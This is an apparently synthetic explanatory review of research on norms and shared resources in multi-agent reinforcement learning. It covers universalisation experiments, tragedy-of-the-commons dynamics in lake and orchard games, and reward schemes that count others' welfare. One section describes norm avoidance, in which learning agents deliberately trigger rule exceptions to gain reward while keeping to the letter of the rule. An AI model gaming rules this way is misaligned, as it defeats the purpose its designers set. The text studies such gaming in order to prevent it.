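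The third method gives the agent a belief about the group's rules to plan with, such as "people here don't allow catches above 10 tons". The agent can use this belief to predict what others will do, and revise it when it sees everyone tolerate a catch of 12 tons. But believing that a rule exists doesn't give the agent a reason to obey it, and a selfish agent can use an accurate belief to predict when a violation will go unpunished. The agent therefore also needs a limit, a penalty or some other reason to comply.

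Alcaraz's (2026) doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, combines explicit rules with learning. A reasoning module weighs arguments from several stakeholders about whether a norm applies in the current situation, and a reinforcement learner learns to do its task while complying with the module's decision. Alcaraz argues that penalties alone work well in complicated environments, but that nobody can be sure what the agent has learned from them. Explicit rules are easier to inspect but work poorly when the consequences of an action are uncertain. While testing the combination, Alcaraz found a different problem, with exceptions.

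### Norm avoidance

Most rules have exceptions, and an agent can sometimes create the circumstances in which one applies. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, where the agent follows the letter of a norm but defeats its purpose. During the Covid-19 lockdowns, some people reportedly adopted dogs because dog owners were allowed out for walks. Neufeld and colleagues studied a version of Pac-Man in which the agent must not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost next to it in self-defence. Eating ghosts earns points, so the agent has an incentive to move next to orange ghosts.

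A larger penalty does not help, because the agent never commits a violation. Take a driverless tram that may exceed the speed limit only if it is running late. It earns more by waiting at a stop for extra passengers, which makes it late, and then speeding to the next one. Alcaraz's remedy is to keep track of who triggered the exception. The agent counts as responsible if another available action would have made the exception less likely. The simplest version of the method then applies three criteria in strict order:

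1. Minimise violations.
2. Minimise breaches of rules that the agent itself made inapplicable.
3. Maximise reward.

Waiting and leaving on time are equal on the first criterion, since neither leads to a violation. Leaving on time is better on the second, so the tram leaves on time regardless of the extra fares.

This version fails when somebody else triggered the exception. Suppose a car may drive on the pavement if the road is completely blocked, but it could also take a slower detour. The car did not block the road, so the second criterion has no effect and the car takes the pavement. A second version of the method adds two criteria before reward, first reaching the goal and then complying with the rule even where an exception applies. With this version, the car takes the detour. A third version also excuses an agent that triggered an exception while pursuing another legitimate goal, such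 as sharing electricity with its neighbours.

Alcaraz compared the methods on six examples. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one of them, and the three versions did so in four, five and all six. The examples are small, contain no randomness and follow directly from Alcaraz's definition of norm avoidance, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the criteria work as designed. The designer also has to specify the norms, exceptions and goals for the agent. Alcaraz mentions another gap that matters for shared resources. Two agents could trigger exceptions for each other, but under the method each agent is responsible only for the exceptions it triggers for itself.

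### "What if everybody felt free to do that?"

People often judge actions that no existing rule covers. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, tested whether they do so by universalisation, which means asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the action. This differs from asking what would happen if everyone actually did it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but everyone already feels free to become one and no harm results, because few people want to.

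In the main story, 20 holidaymakers fish sustainably at a lake when a powerful new hook comes on the market. The hook does no harm if fewer than three people use it, but the fish die out if more than seven do. John wants to use it and knows that nobody else will. In one version, the others don't want to catch more fish. In the other, they would all like to use the hook but have decided not to because they worry about the fish stock. The actual consequences of John's action are the same in both versions, and no rule forbids it. Across this and four similar stories, 76 per cent of about 600 participants found the action acceptable when nobody else was interested, compared with 44 per cent when everybody was.

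Participants might have taken the others' restraint as a sign that a norm against the hook already existed. A second experiment therefore kept the number of people who held back the same and varied whether widespread use would harm the fish. John's action was acceptable to 51 per cent of participants when it would, and to 93 per cent when it would not. In another experiment, John ran a tour boat and would lose nothing if the fish died, yet participants still cared whether others wanted to do the same. They seem to have considered everyone's welfare, not only John's.

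Levine and colleagues express the idea as a formula for the probability that someone finds the action acceptable:

P = 1 / (1 + exp( τ [ U(0) − U(n) ] + β ))

n is the number of people who would act if they felt free to, U(n) is how well things would go for the group if they all did, τ is how strongly the difference between that outcome and nobody acting affects the judgment, and β is a general leaning towards yes or no. The formula compares nobody using the hook with everyone interested using it, even though most of them will never act, whereas a maximiser of actual outcomes would compare nobody using it with one person using it.

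Not everyone reasons this way. When the same people judged John's action for six different values of n, 55 per cent always found it acceptable and 18 per cent never did. The remaining 27 per cent changed their answer, mostly around the number at which the fish would begin to die. The researchers excluded many people for failing questions about the story, including half of the 700 in this experiment, so the percentages may not hold for people in general. Participants in these studies also only judged what John did, which is easier than giving up fish themselves.

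The team also tested 191 children aged 4 to 11. In one story, Jimmy wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. Either he is the only child who wants one, or all the children want one but have left the stones alone to preserve the path. In their answers to the first story they heard, children were more likely to say that taking the stone was okay when only Jimmy wanted one, and the researchers found no effect of age. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had thought that such reasoning appears only in adults, usually after training in philosophy. But the effect in children was small. Of the 180 who judged two stories, 143 gave the same answer to both, 26 changed their answer in the expected direction and 11 changed it in the opposite direction.

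### When people break rules

People also make exceptions to rules they accept. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) studies this with queues. A customer in a delicatessen who drops a spoon can probably go to the front for a new one, and so can someone who wants a glass of tap water. Someone who wants to buy a soda cannot, even if serving it takes no longer than pouring the water. So the delay to others can't fully explain which exceptions people accept.

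The researchers collected judgments about 25 such scenarios, set in a delicatessen, at an airport and outside a bathroom, and analysed the answers of 301 people. Participants also estimated how long each person would delay the queue, how much that person would gain, and what would happen if people could always jump the queue for that reason. Awad and colleagues propose that people usually apply the rule quickly, and think harder when a case looks unusual. They may then consider outcomes, as when judging someone who shoves a stranger out of the path of a train, or they may consider agreement, as when judging someone who takes coffee from a colleague who would not mind.

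Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, turn this into a proposal for AI. Contractualism is the view that people should act on terms that everyone affected could agree to. Working out those terms is expensive, so the proposal is that an AI system should use cheaper approximations when they are good enough. It could follow an existing rule, universalise, simulate a negotiation or, at the most expensive end, ask the people concerned. The system chooses the method with the highest value of

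E[ Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ ] − cost of the method

where Δu₁ is what the first person gains compared with having no agreement, and so on for all n people. The product is Nash welfare again, applied to gains.

An agent of this kind would treat a rule as a summary of an agreement, and could consider what the agreement was for. It might then interpret a sign that reads "emergency vehicles only" as allowing a doctor's car on an urgent call, but not an ambulance whose driver is visiting a friend. In principle, this approach also deals with norm avoidance, because the other parties would never have agreed to an exception that an agent could trigger at will.

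Levine and colleagues tested part of the proposal by prompting four language models with 240 cases an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner is out of reach. In half of the cases, breaking a rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to apply rules wrote little and did well on the ordinary cases, but often failed on these harder ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the most. Models told to choose between the two methods fell in between on both accuracy and length. Simulated negotiation was bound to have an advantage, because the researchers had labelled the correct answers themselves according to what the parties would agree to. The experiment shows that a prompt can make a model switch methods, but not that the contractualist answers are right or that a model would stick to them if it had something to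 gain by departing from them.

### Are norms simply more values?

In this proposal a rule is a shortcut to maximising something. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, go further and treat ethical theories in general, including those based on rules, as ways to approximate one moral value function with less computation. They assume at the start that this function has the same form as the return in reinforcement learning, so their framework cannot be evidence that morality has that form.

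Psychologists have a version of the idea that is easier to test. Morris and Cushman (2018), in *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance*, place the leading explanations of why people obey norms within reinforcement learning. A norm could change what people expect to happen, such as disapproval, change how rewarding an outcome feels, through guilt or pride, or leave a habit that outlasts the praise and punishment that created it. In each case people choose what they value most, and the norm helps determine that value. Morris and Cushman note that dopamine circuits show signs of the same algorithms that learn habits from reward, and they cite studies that link fair and cooperative choices to brain activity associated with reward. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, list reinforcement learning alongside rival explanations, including shared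 intentions and mental adaptations specific to norms.

If the value-guided account is right, people too will break a norm when the gain is large enough to outweigh the drawbacks, including guilt. But the account can fit almost any behaviour. Bowling and colleagues' theorem implies that anyone whose preferences are consistent enough can be described as maximising some reward, provided the reward may depend on the past. Even a person who always keeps promises fits this description if promise-keeping has a large enough value. The disagreement is therefore meaningful only if it is about how people think, specifically whether they weigh the norm against the gain or leave the forbidden option out of consideration.

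The fishing-hook experiments of Levine and colleagues rule out a simple form of the account, in which people value only actual consequences. They leave open a form in which people also value acting in ways that everyone could safely adopt. To test that form, researchers would have to estimate how strongly people value acting this way in one set of cases and use the estimate to predict choices in another, with real money at stake.

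Changing the stakes would also help distinguish norm following from reward maximisation. Suppose a fisher gains 6 by breaking the catch limit and pays a certain fine of 2. If the fisher only adds up values, raising both the gain and the fine by 3 should make no difference, because the net gain is still 4. If the fisher takes the fine as a sign of how seriously the group regards the rule, the higher fine should reduce violations. A defender of the value-guided account could answer that the higher fine also increases guilt, but would then need a way to measure guilt separately from the choice it is meant to explain. Response times could also help, because people who never consider the forbidden option should decide just as quickly when it becomes more tempting, while people who weigh it should slow down as the two options come closer in value.

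Few experiments are designed to separate the two views. Morris and Cushman point out that many studies vary a condition such as time pressure and measure how generous people become, without also varying whether a norm is present. One study did try to instil a competitive norm in some participants and a cooperative one in others. Time pressure made even the competitive group more cooperative, which might suggest that it brings out kindness rather than obedience to norms. But the two groups' average contributions differed by only about one cent out of forty, so the competitive group had probably never adopted its norm.

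## Why learners that pursue only their own reward exhaust a shared resource

Suppose the five agents on the lake have no norm, and each wants only the largest total catch for itself. Four of them take 10 tons from the full lake and the fifth takes 20. The 40 tons that remain double to 80 instead of 100. The group must leave 50 tons in the water for the lake to be full again by the third month, so it can catch only 30 tons in the second month instead of 50. If all five share that loss equally, each catches 6 tons instead of 10.

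| | First month | Second month | Change from taking 10 each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfisher | 20 | 6 | +6 |
| Each of the others | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| All five together | 60 | 30 | −10 |

When five agents share a lake, one that takes 20 tons of fish instead of 10 leaves the group with 20 fewer tons a month later. Its own share of that loss is only 4 tons, less than the extra 10 it caught. Every agent has the same incentive to overfish, and if all five take 20 tons in the same month, they empty the lake.

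### Patience does not cure self-interest

Each extra ton caught now means two fewer tons next month. In a group of n agents that share the loss equally, each loses 2/n tons, which are worth 2γ/n tons now. An extra ton therefore pays when

1 > 2γ/n

With five agents and γ = 0.9, an agent that takes the ton loses only 0.36 tons of its own discounted future catch. A sole owner loses the full 2γ tons, so the threshold for conserving the fish is again γ = one half. With two or more agents, each agent's loss of 2γ/n is below 1 for every γ below 1, so even a very patient agent gains by overfishing if it pursues only its own reward.

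The 2 in the formula is the rate at which fish multiply. If the fish tripled every month, two agents with γ above 2/3 would hold back, though five still would not. Perolat and colleagues state the general economic rule that agents keep taking as long as their share of the damage is smaller than their gain from one more unit.

The calculation assumes that the others cut their catches to repair the damage, and overfishing on this lake benefits the overfisher only if they do. Suppose instead that the fifth agent takes 20 tons once and everybody then goes on asking for 10. The stock falls from 100 tons to 80, then 60, then 20, and the agents empty the lake in the fourth month. The overfisher ends the year with 44 tons instead of 120.

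### When restraint is an equilibrium

The agents can exploit this by refusing to make up for anyone. Suppose each follows the policy "take 10 tons from a full lake, and as much as possible from any other lake". Overuse shows up as a lower stock the next month, so nobody needs to know who was responsible. An agent that means to break the policy does best to take all 60 tons that the others leave, since they will empty the lake next month anyway. Restraint is worth 10/(1 − γ), so it pays when

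10/(1 − γ) ≥ 60, that is, γ ≥ 5/6

At γ = 0.9, restraint is worth 100 tons and the grab 60. At γ = 0.8, restraint is worth only 50.

The threat is credible, because once four agents are emptying the lake, the fifth gains nothing by leaving fish in it. For the same reason, all five emptying the lake in the first month is also an equilibrium, however patient they are. Self-interest alone doesn't determine which of the two equilibria they reach.

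Agents in larger groups must be more patient to keep following the policy. If the lake holds 20 tons for each of n agents, an agent that breaks the policy can take 10(n + 1) tons at once, and the threshold becomes γ ≥ n/(n + 1). For 200 agents, that is about 0.995, unless something limits how much one boat can land.

### Selfish reasons to be generous

Agents that need a healthy partner have another selfish reason to share. *Generosity, Selfishness and Exploitation as Optimal Greedy Strategies for Resource Sharing* (Mazzolini and Celani, 2019) models vampire bats, which often give blood to roost-mates that found none that night. A bat fails to feed on about 18 per cent of nights and may starve after two such nights in a row. "Greedy" in the title means each player maximises only its own discounted income.

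Each night, one of two players, chosen at random, forages. A healthy forager brings home one unit of food and either splits it equally or keeps more for itself. A player that gets less than half a unit is too weak to find anything if its turn comes next. Suppose both are equally likely to forage and a selfish forager keeps everything. If both always share, each has a return of 0.5/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. A forager that always keeps everything gets a full unit tonight, but there is an even chance that its weakened partner forages next, and then neither eats again. Its return is 1/(1 − γ/2), so sharing is better when γ is above 2/3. At γ = 0.9, sharing returns 5 units and keeping everything returns about 1.8.

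Mazzolini and Celani's general condition for both players to be generous is

γ > 2δ / (1 − |s| + 2δ)

A selfish forager keeps a share of (1 + δ)/2, so δ = 1 means keeping everything. The number s measures how unequally the two players forage. It is 0 if they are equally likely to forage and 1 or −1 if the same player always does. Generosity therefore requires a long horizon and players who forage about equally often. With γ at 0.7 and a selfish share of three quarters, a player that forages nine nights in ten does best to be selfish while its partner shares equally on its rare turns. Generosity also requires a moderate amount of food, because when food is scarce even half is too little to keep the partner healthy, and when it is plentiful a selfish forager's leftovers are enough.

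Each player only needs to see whether the other is healthy, not remember what it did. But each depends on one partner, so the harm from selfishness comes back to the player that caused it, whereas on the lake most of the harm falls on others. Mutual selfishness can also be an equilibrium in the bat model if foragers can keep everything, because a player then has no reason to feed a partner that never shares. Mazzolini and Celani solved for the equilibrium mathematically and did not train any learners, so their result shows that selfish players could settle on generosity, but not whether learners would find it.

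### Why learners miss the better equilibrium

Bharadwaj and colleagues' self-interested Q-learners emptied the lake in the first month, even though their discount factor γ was 0.9, above the threshold of 5/6. Three features of how these agents learn make restraint hard to find.

Q-learning estimates the value of an action from its past results, which works well if the action keeps having the same results. If the other four agents take 10 tons each, an agent that takes 10 from a full lake finds it full again next month. If the others later take 20 tons each, the same action leaves 10 tons, which grow to only 20. Researchers call an environment that changes in this way non-stationary, and the proof that Q-learning converges does not cover it. Leibo and colleagues add that independent learners do not reason about one another's learning, which they regard as a form of bounded rationality. Such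 a learner cannot work out that its own restraint might lead the others to learn restraint too.

Exploration also looks like defection, because the other agents see the stock fall but can't tell whether the overfishing was random or deliberate. Suppose all five agents have learned to take 10 tons but still choose at random a tenth of the time among the eight catch sizes in Bharadwaj and colleagues' version of the lake. Five of those sizes are above 10 tons, so at least one agent takes too much in about 28 per cent of months, or about 85 per cent if the agents choose at random half of the time. A policy of emptying the lake after every fall in the stock would destroy it within months. Earlier in training, when all choices are random, the five agents try to take about 106 tons a month on average, which is more than the lake can hold. They then learn mostly from lakes that are collapsing, where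 restraint has little value.

Finally, an agent that overfishes gets the benefit immediately, while the harm comes later and affects every agent. When an agent takes 20 tons, its reward immediately rises by 10. The next month it observes a smaller stock, which any of the other four agents could equally have caused. The learning rule can attribute the loss to the action that caused it, but only through estimates that keep shifting as the other agents change their behaviour.

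### Rivalry over apples and prey

Leibo and colleagues' 2017 experiments used two grid games, each played by two learners with separate neural networks. In Gathering, players earn 1 for each apple they collect. They can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice leaves the game for a while. Firing earns no reward, so its only use is to remove a rival for the apples. After 40 million steps of training, players fired often if apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less if apples were plentiful. Gathering shows how rivalry over a resource develops, but the players cannot destroy the resource, because the apples reappear after a fixed delay however many the players pick.

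In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a single prey. When one of them catches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are within it. The wolves learned to hunt together more often when the bonus for a joint catch was larger or the distance was longer. They either met first and then hunted, or one found the prey and waited for the other.

In both games, players with a higher γ defected more readily. Leibo and colleagues suggest that this happens in Gathering because aiming at a rival takes time now but brings extra apples later, which suits a patient player. So patience can fail to curb self-interest and even make slow forms of aggression worthwhile.

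Larger neural networks made players less cooperative in Gathering, where they fired more, and more cooperative in Wolfpack, where they hunted together more. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and coordinating with a partner is harder than hunting alone. In each game, larger networks got better at the harder behaviour, whether or not it was cooperative. A table of payoffs would not show this difference, because the researchers found Prisoner's Dilemmas in both games when they compared whole policies.

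### An orchard with twelve agents

Perolat and colleagues' apple game adds the possibility of ruin. Whether an apple grows back depends on how many others hang within two squares of the empty spot:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| 5 or more | 10% |

Twelve learners share the orchard, and each earns 1 for every apple it picks. An apple takes about 10 steps to grow back on average in a well-stocked patch, and about 100 when only one apple remains nearby. A stripped patch stays bare until the game restarts after 1,000 steps. The learners use a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so an apple 200 steps away counts as about 0.13 now. They can also fire a beam that removes any learner it hits for 25 steps.

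One agent's return says little about how the group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures:

- Efficiency is the total reward of all agents.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect apples. It is low if they eat everything early.
- Peace measures how much of the time agents are in the game instead of sitting out after a hit.

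The group went through three phases. In the first, which the researchers call naïvety, the agents were clumsy and the orchard stayed healthy. This lasted about 900 games. In the second, called tragedy, the agents became so good at finding apples that they stripped the orchard about halfway through each game. At the low point of this phase, the group collected less than half as many apples as when the agents had moved at random, even though each agent had become more competent. Testing only whether the agents had learned to pick apples would not have revealed the problem.

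From about game 1,500, in the phase called maturity, efficiency and sustainability recovered, and efficiency ended slightly above its original level. But peace declined because the agents had learned to shoot one another, at first only when apples were very scarce and later when they were more plentiful. This kept several agents out of the game at any time, so fewer were picking and the apples had time to regrow. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often still stripped the orchard, even late in training. The recovery therefore depended heavily on conflict, which partly substituted for restraint.

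### Exclusion and inequality

An agent that can keep the others out of a patch has a reason to conserve it, as a sole owner would. To test this, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent learned to guard a small territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more than the others, which generally stripped the rest of the map.

The researchers then let all twelve agents use the beam on maps with different walls. Returns were more unequal where an area had a single entrance and was therefore easy to defend. The first agent to learn to guard an area could take most of the rewards for a long time. On one map, where apples grew more densely in one area than elsewhere, the others never caught up. On maps with several entrances or no walls, learning early gave no such advantage.

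Perolat and colleagues also used Schelling diagrams to compare the incentives to use the beam at different points in training. These diagrams show the average return from each of two choices, depending on how many other players make the same choice. After 3,000 games, players with a policy of shooting earned more than those without one, whatever the others did, so the equilibrium was for everyone to shoot. But the group's average return was highest when seven players did not shoot. Guarding and shooting can therefore save the apples but still leave the group with a lower return than it could have had.

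Real fishers have also divided fishing grounds into territories. Hertz and colleagues note that in long-lasting fisheries, the rules mostly concern where, when and how to fish rather than how much. In laboratory games with a similar resource, people who could talk but not punish one another divided the space into regions of equal size. The learners could not negotiate such a division, and each territory went to whichever learner first managed to defend it.

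### The recovery depends on the learning algorithm

Perolat and colleagues used a deep Q-network, which combines Q-learning with a neural network and learns repeatedly from stored experience. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced both the tragedy and the recovery with that algorithm. They then trained agents on the same reward with PPO, now a common method, which adjusts the policy directly from recent experience. These agents overharvested and never recovered, even with prolonged training and different algorithm settings.

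Caftory and colleagues suggest that an agent that learns only from recent experience sees only stripped orchards once overharvesting has set in, whereas stored experience may preserve some record of healthy ones. They did not test this explanation by adding a store of old experience to PPO. Leibo and colleagues' results fit it loosely, since players with a larger store defected less in both of their games. However, Leibo and colleagues explain this differently. Extra experience helped players dodge the beam in Gathering and coordinate in Wolfpack. Whatever the explanation, not every self-interested learner reaches the mature phase, even with enough practice.

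### Test suites in 2025 and 2026

Many researchers now use shared collections of such games instead of building their own. The best known is Melting Pot, which Google DeepMind released in 2021 and expanded in 2022. It is still in use. For example, *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) tests its method on Melting Pot's open orchard, among other games. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a newer collection in which actions can vary continuously, describes Melting Pot as the existing benchmark closest to it in spirit.

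Melting Pot needs a great deal of computing power. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds nine social dilemmas, mainly from Melting Pot, to run on graphics processors, and training is at least 50 times faster. A billion steps of the simplest games take less than three hours, down from 150 hours or more.

The faster games give a clear picture of what self-interest costs. Guo and colleagues trained PPO agents either on their own reward or on a common reward:

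| Game | Return with own reward | Return with common reward |
|---|---|---|
| Orchard without walls | 67 | 420 |
| Orchard with two rooms | 71 | 338 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 726 |

In Clean Up, apples grow only if an agent cleans a river, and cleaning earns no direct reward. In Coop Mining, agents can mine iron alone or gold together. The loss from self-interest is much smaller than in Clean Up, because an agent that works alone still finds plenty of iron. Games also differ in how much reward agents must share before they cooperate, an amount related to the game's "self-interest level".

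Guo and colleagues also mixed agents from the two kinds of training. In the orchard without walls, a single self-interested agent severely reduced everyone else's returns because it took the last apple from patch after patch. With two rooms, comparable harm required more than one such agent, because an agent that had stripped one room had to find its way into the other before it could do more damage.

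Agents may memorise the rules of a fixed game. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) therefore varies the maps and hides some of the rules of Clean Up and the orchard. An apple's colour and ripeness determine its reward and how fast the tree regrows, and the ripeness that gives the most reward need not be the one that leads to the fastest regrowth. Each game draws its rules from tens of millions of combinations. The agents in this study are language models instead of small learners, and every team eventually emptied the orchard. Training agents that adapt to the hidden rules remains an open problem.

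### What small learners can and cannot show

These simulations are good for isolating causes. Perolat and colleagues could remove the beam, give it to one agent or open another entrance, and watch what changed. Researchers can't make such controlled changes in a real fishery. The simulations also showed that agents can form territories through trial and error alone, without bargaining or understanding why the apples disappear.

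Self-interested Q-learners emptied the lake in the first month whether there were 5 of them or 200, but the effect of a team reward depended heavily on group size. With a team reward, Bharadwaj and colleagues' 5 agents caught far more when they explored less, whereas 200 agents caught more when they explored more. The 200 agents emptied the lake in the first month when a tenth of their training actions were random, but the lake lasted more than five months on average when half were. An experimenter who had tried only one group size could have drawn the wrong conclusion about how much agents should explore.

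The experimenter also chooses the reward. An agent in the orchard earns 1 for its hundredth apple, as it did for its first, and has nothing else to do with its time. Real fishers can have enough fish, look for other work or care what their neighbours think. The agents might not have exhausted the orchard if they had stopped earning rewards once they had eaten enough. Using the beam takes only the time needed to aim, whereas participants in some laboratory experiments had to pay a fee to fine somebody. If using the beam had also reduced an agent's own reward, the recovery that Perolat and colleagues observed might not have happened.

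Small learners also start with no knowledge, so unlike people, they have to discover what an apple is while learning whether to leave it on the tree. Hertz and colleagues point out that games this detailed are too complex for standard game theory to solve. On the lake, a few lines of arithmetic show that restraint is an equilibrium at γ = 0.9, even though Q-learners fail to find it. Nobody can do that arithmetic for the orchard, so when learners strip it, the experimenter cannot tell whether there was no sustainable equilibrium or the learners failed to reach one.

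## Simulations: rewards that count other agents' welfare

The most direct remedy for overuse leaves the learning algorithm alone and changes the number it maximises. Each agent's reward then includes part of what the others receive:

new reward = own reward + w × (sum of the other agents' rewards)

When the weight w on other agents' welfare is 0, the agent is selfish. At w = 1 it values everyone equally, which amounts to a team reward, and above 1 it values others more than itself. A negative weight makes it competitive, because it then gains when others lose.

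On the lake, agents can hold back with less concern for one another than a team reward gives them. With five agents and γ at 0.9, an extra ton costs each of them 0.36 tons of discounted future catch. An agent that also counts the losses of the other four gains nothing from the extra ton once

0.36 × (1 + 4w) ≥ 1, that is, w ≥ 0.44

With two agents a weight of 0.11 is enough, and with 200 agents the weight has to be about 0.55.

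### How much self-interest a dilemma tolerates

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, looked for the same threshold in games that are too complicated for such arithmetic. They describe the weights as shares. Each agent keeps a fraction s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so its new reward is

s × own reward + (1 − s) × average reward of the others

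A selfish agent has s = 1, and a team reward for n agents corresponds to s = 1/n. The self-interest level of a game is the largest s at which every agent prefers to cooperate. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) introduced this measure for simpler games and predicted that it would fall as more players join. On the lake, it equals 2γ/n under the assumptions above, so each agent can keep at most 36 per cent of its reward when there are five agents and less than 1 per cent when there are 200.

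Willis and colleagues first trained PPO agents on their own rewards, starting with one agent and adding the others one at a time. They then lowered s in steps until the group's total reward was statistically as good as the best they measured. Starting with selfish agents made the test demanding, because the agents had to replace what they had already learned with cooperation.

| Game | Agents | Self-interest level | Share kept under a team reward |
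|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | not a social dilemma | 0.20 |

In the Commons Harvest orchard, the average total reward rose abruptly from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29, where an agent values its own apple two and a half times as much as anyone else's. In Clean Up, it rose more gradually, from 3,646 at s = 0.33 to 4,613 at s = 0.25, where the ratio is two to one. The estimates are rough because the researchers tried only nine values of s, with five training runs each.

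Groups of two to four selfish agents kept Commons Harvest productive in all five runs, while groups of five to seven depleted it. This fits the arithmetic of the lake. But the researchers measured thresholds only for the full groups, so their results don't show how quickly the threshold falls with each added agent.

In Externality Mushrooms, even a selfish agent does better by eating green mushrooms than red ones, although the immediate rewards suggest a dilemma. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 divided among all five agents. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones also gets a share when others eat the new ones. Agents that started learning together did not discover this and ate almost only red mushrooms. Agents that joined one at a time did discover it, and sharing rewards then made their results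 slightly worse. The first group did poorly because its agents learned poorly, and there was no conflict of interest for a change of reward to remove.

### Credit in large teams

In Commons Harvest and Clean Up, agents that had first learned to play alone did better with rewards set at the self-interest level than with a full team reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that a team reward makes it harder for an agent to tell what its actions achieved. Some agents may then become "lazy" and contribute little, because they receive the reward anyway.

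The difficulty grows with team size. If every agent's catch varies independently by the same typical amount, the other four agents in a team of five together cause twice as much variation in the shared reward as an agent's own catch does. In a team of 200, the others cause 14 times as much. The signal is clearer when each agent keeps a larger share of its own reward. With seven agents and s = 0.29, an agent's own catch causes about as much variation as the other six together, compared with 0.4 times as much under a team reward.

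Agents can still fail to coordinate when credit assignment is clearer. At their best, the seven agents in Commons Harvest together collected less than one agent had collected alone. With a team reward, all seven would have gained if six had stood in an empty corner while the seventh harvested.

### Guilt and envy

A fixed weight takes no account of who is ahead. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that many people dislike inequality in both directions, and Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned their model into a reward for learners:

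Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(n − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Both sums run over the other agents. The first penalty, which the researchers loosely call envy, applies when others earn more than the agent, and the second, guilt, applies when the agent earns more than others. Their strongest results came from α = 5 and β = 0.05. With these values, if one fisher lands 20 tons and four others land 10 each, guilt lowers the first fisher's reward from 20 to 19.5, and envy lowers each of the others' from 10 to −2.5.

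For an agent ahead of everyone, the formula reduces to (1 − β) times its own reward plus β times the others' average, so guilt gives positive weight to others' rewards only when the agent is ahead of them. Envy gives negative weight to the reward of anyone ahead of the agent. Since agents pick apples at different times, Hughes and colleagues compare running totals in which older rewards count for less. Each apple stays in these totals for many steps, so guilt has more effect than one would expect from a β of 0.05.

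Groups of five agents played Cleanup, the river-cleaning game, and Harvest, another orchard game. In both games a player can fine another, which takes 1 from its own reward and 50 from the target's. With guilt, two of the five agents in Cleanup regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group's return rose. Envy did not help there. In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement, but a single envious agent was enough to make the harvest sustainable, because it fined those who took too much.

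Hughes and colleagues attribute the contrast to what the agents have to learn. A guilty agent in Cleanup soon learns that cleaning lowers its penalty, because more apples grow for the others. In Harvest it has to refrain from picking apples, and how that affects inequality depends on their changing arrangement. A fine gives a clearer signal because it comes at the time of the offence. When the researchers delayed the guilt or envy penalties, the benefit disappeared. This is good evidence that the penalties help by giving overuse an immediate consequence, which the ordinary reward does not do.

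Envious agents saved the orchard, but the group lost a great deal of reward to fines. Envy can also be purely destructive. In a smaller test, two players had separate supplies of apples, one twice as large as the other, and the poorer player could press a button that removed the richer one's remaining apples. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained no apples. A dislike of inequality is therefore an unreliable substitute for concern about welfare, since equality is perfect even when nobody has any fish.

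### Social value orientation

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for a person's preferences about dividing resources between self and others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) lists selfish people, who maximise their own outcome, competitive people, who maximise their lead, prosocial people, who maximise the joint outcome, and altruists, who maximise what others get. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express such an orientation as an angle:

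θ = arctan( others' average reward / own reward )

Equal rewards give 45°. A fisher with 20 tons among others with 10 is at about 27°. Each agent has a target angle, and its reward falls in proportion to its distance from the target:

U = r − w × |θ(target) − θ|

A target of 0° is selfish and one of 90° is altruistic. The researchers trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play versions of Harvest and Cleanup. In some populations all agents had the same target, while in others the targets varied between agents.

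| Targets in the population | Harvest: total return | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Populations with a uniform target of 45° shared almost equally in Harvest but collected little, because equal shares of a small total already satisfy the formula. Pure altruists collected far more but divided it very unequally. Some agents still had to eat the apples even though all of them preferred that others have them, and a few specialised in eating while most did the work.

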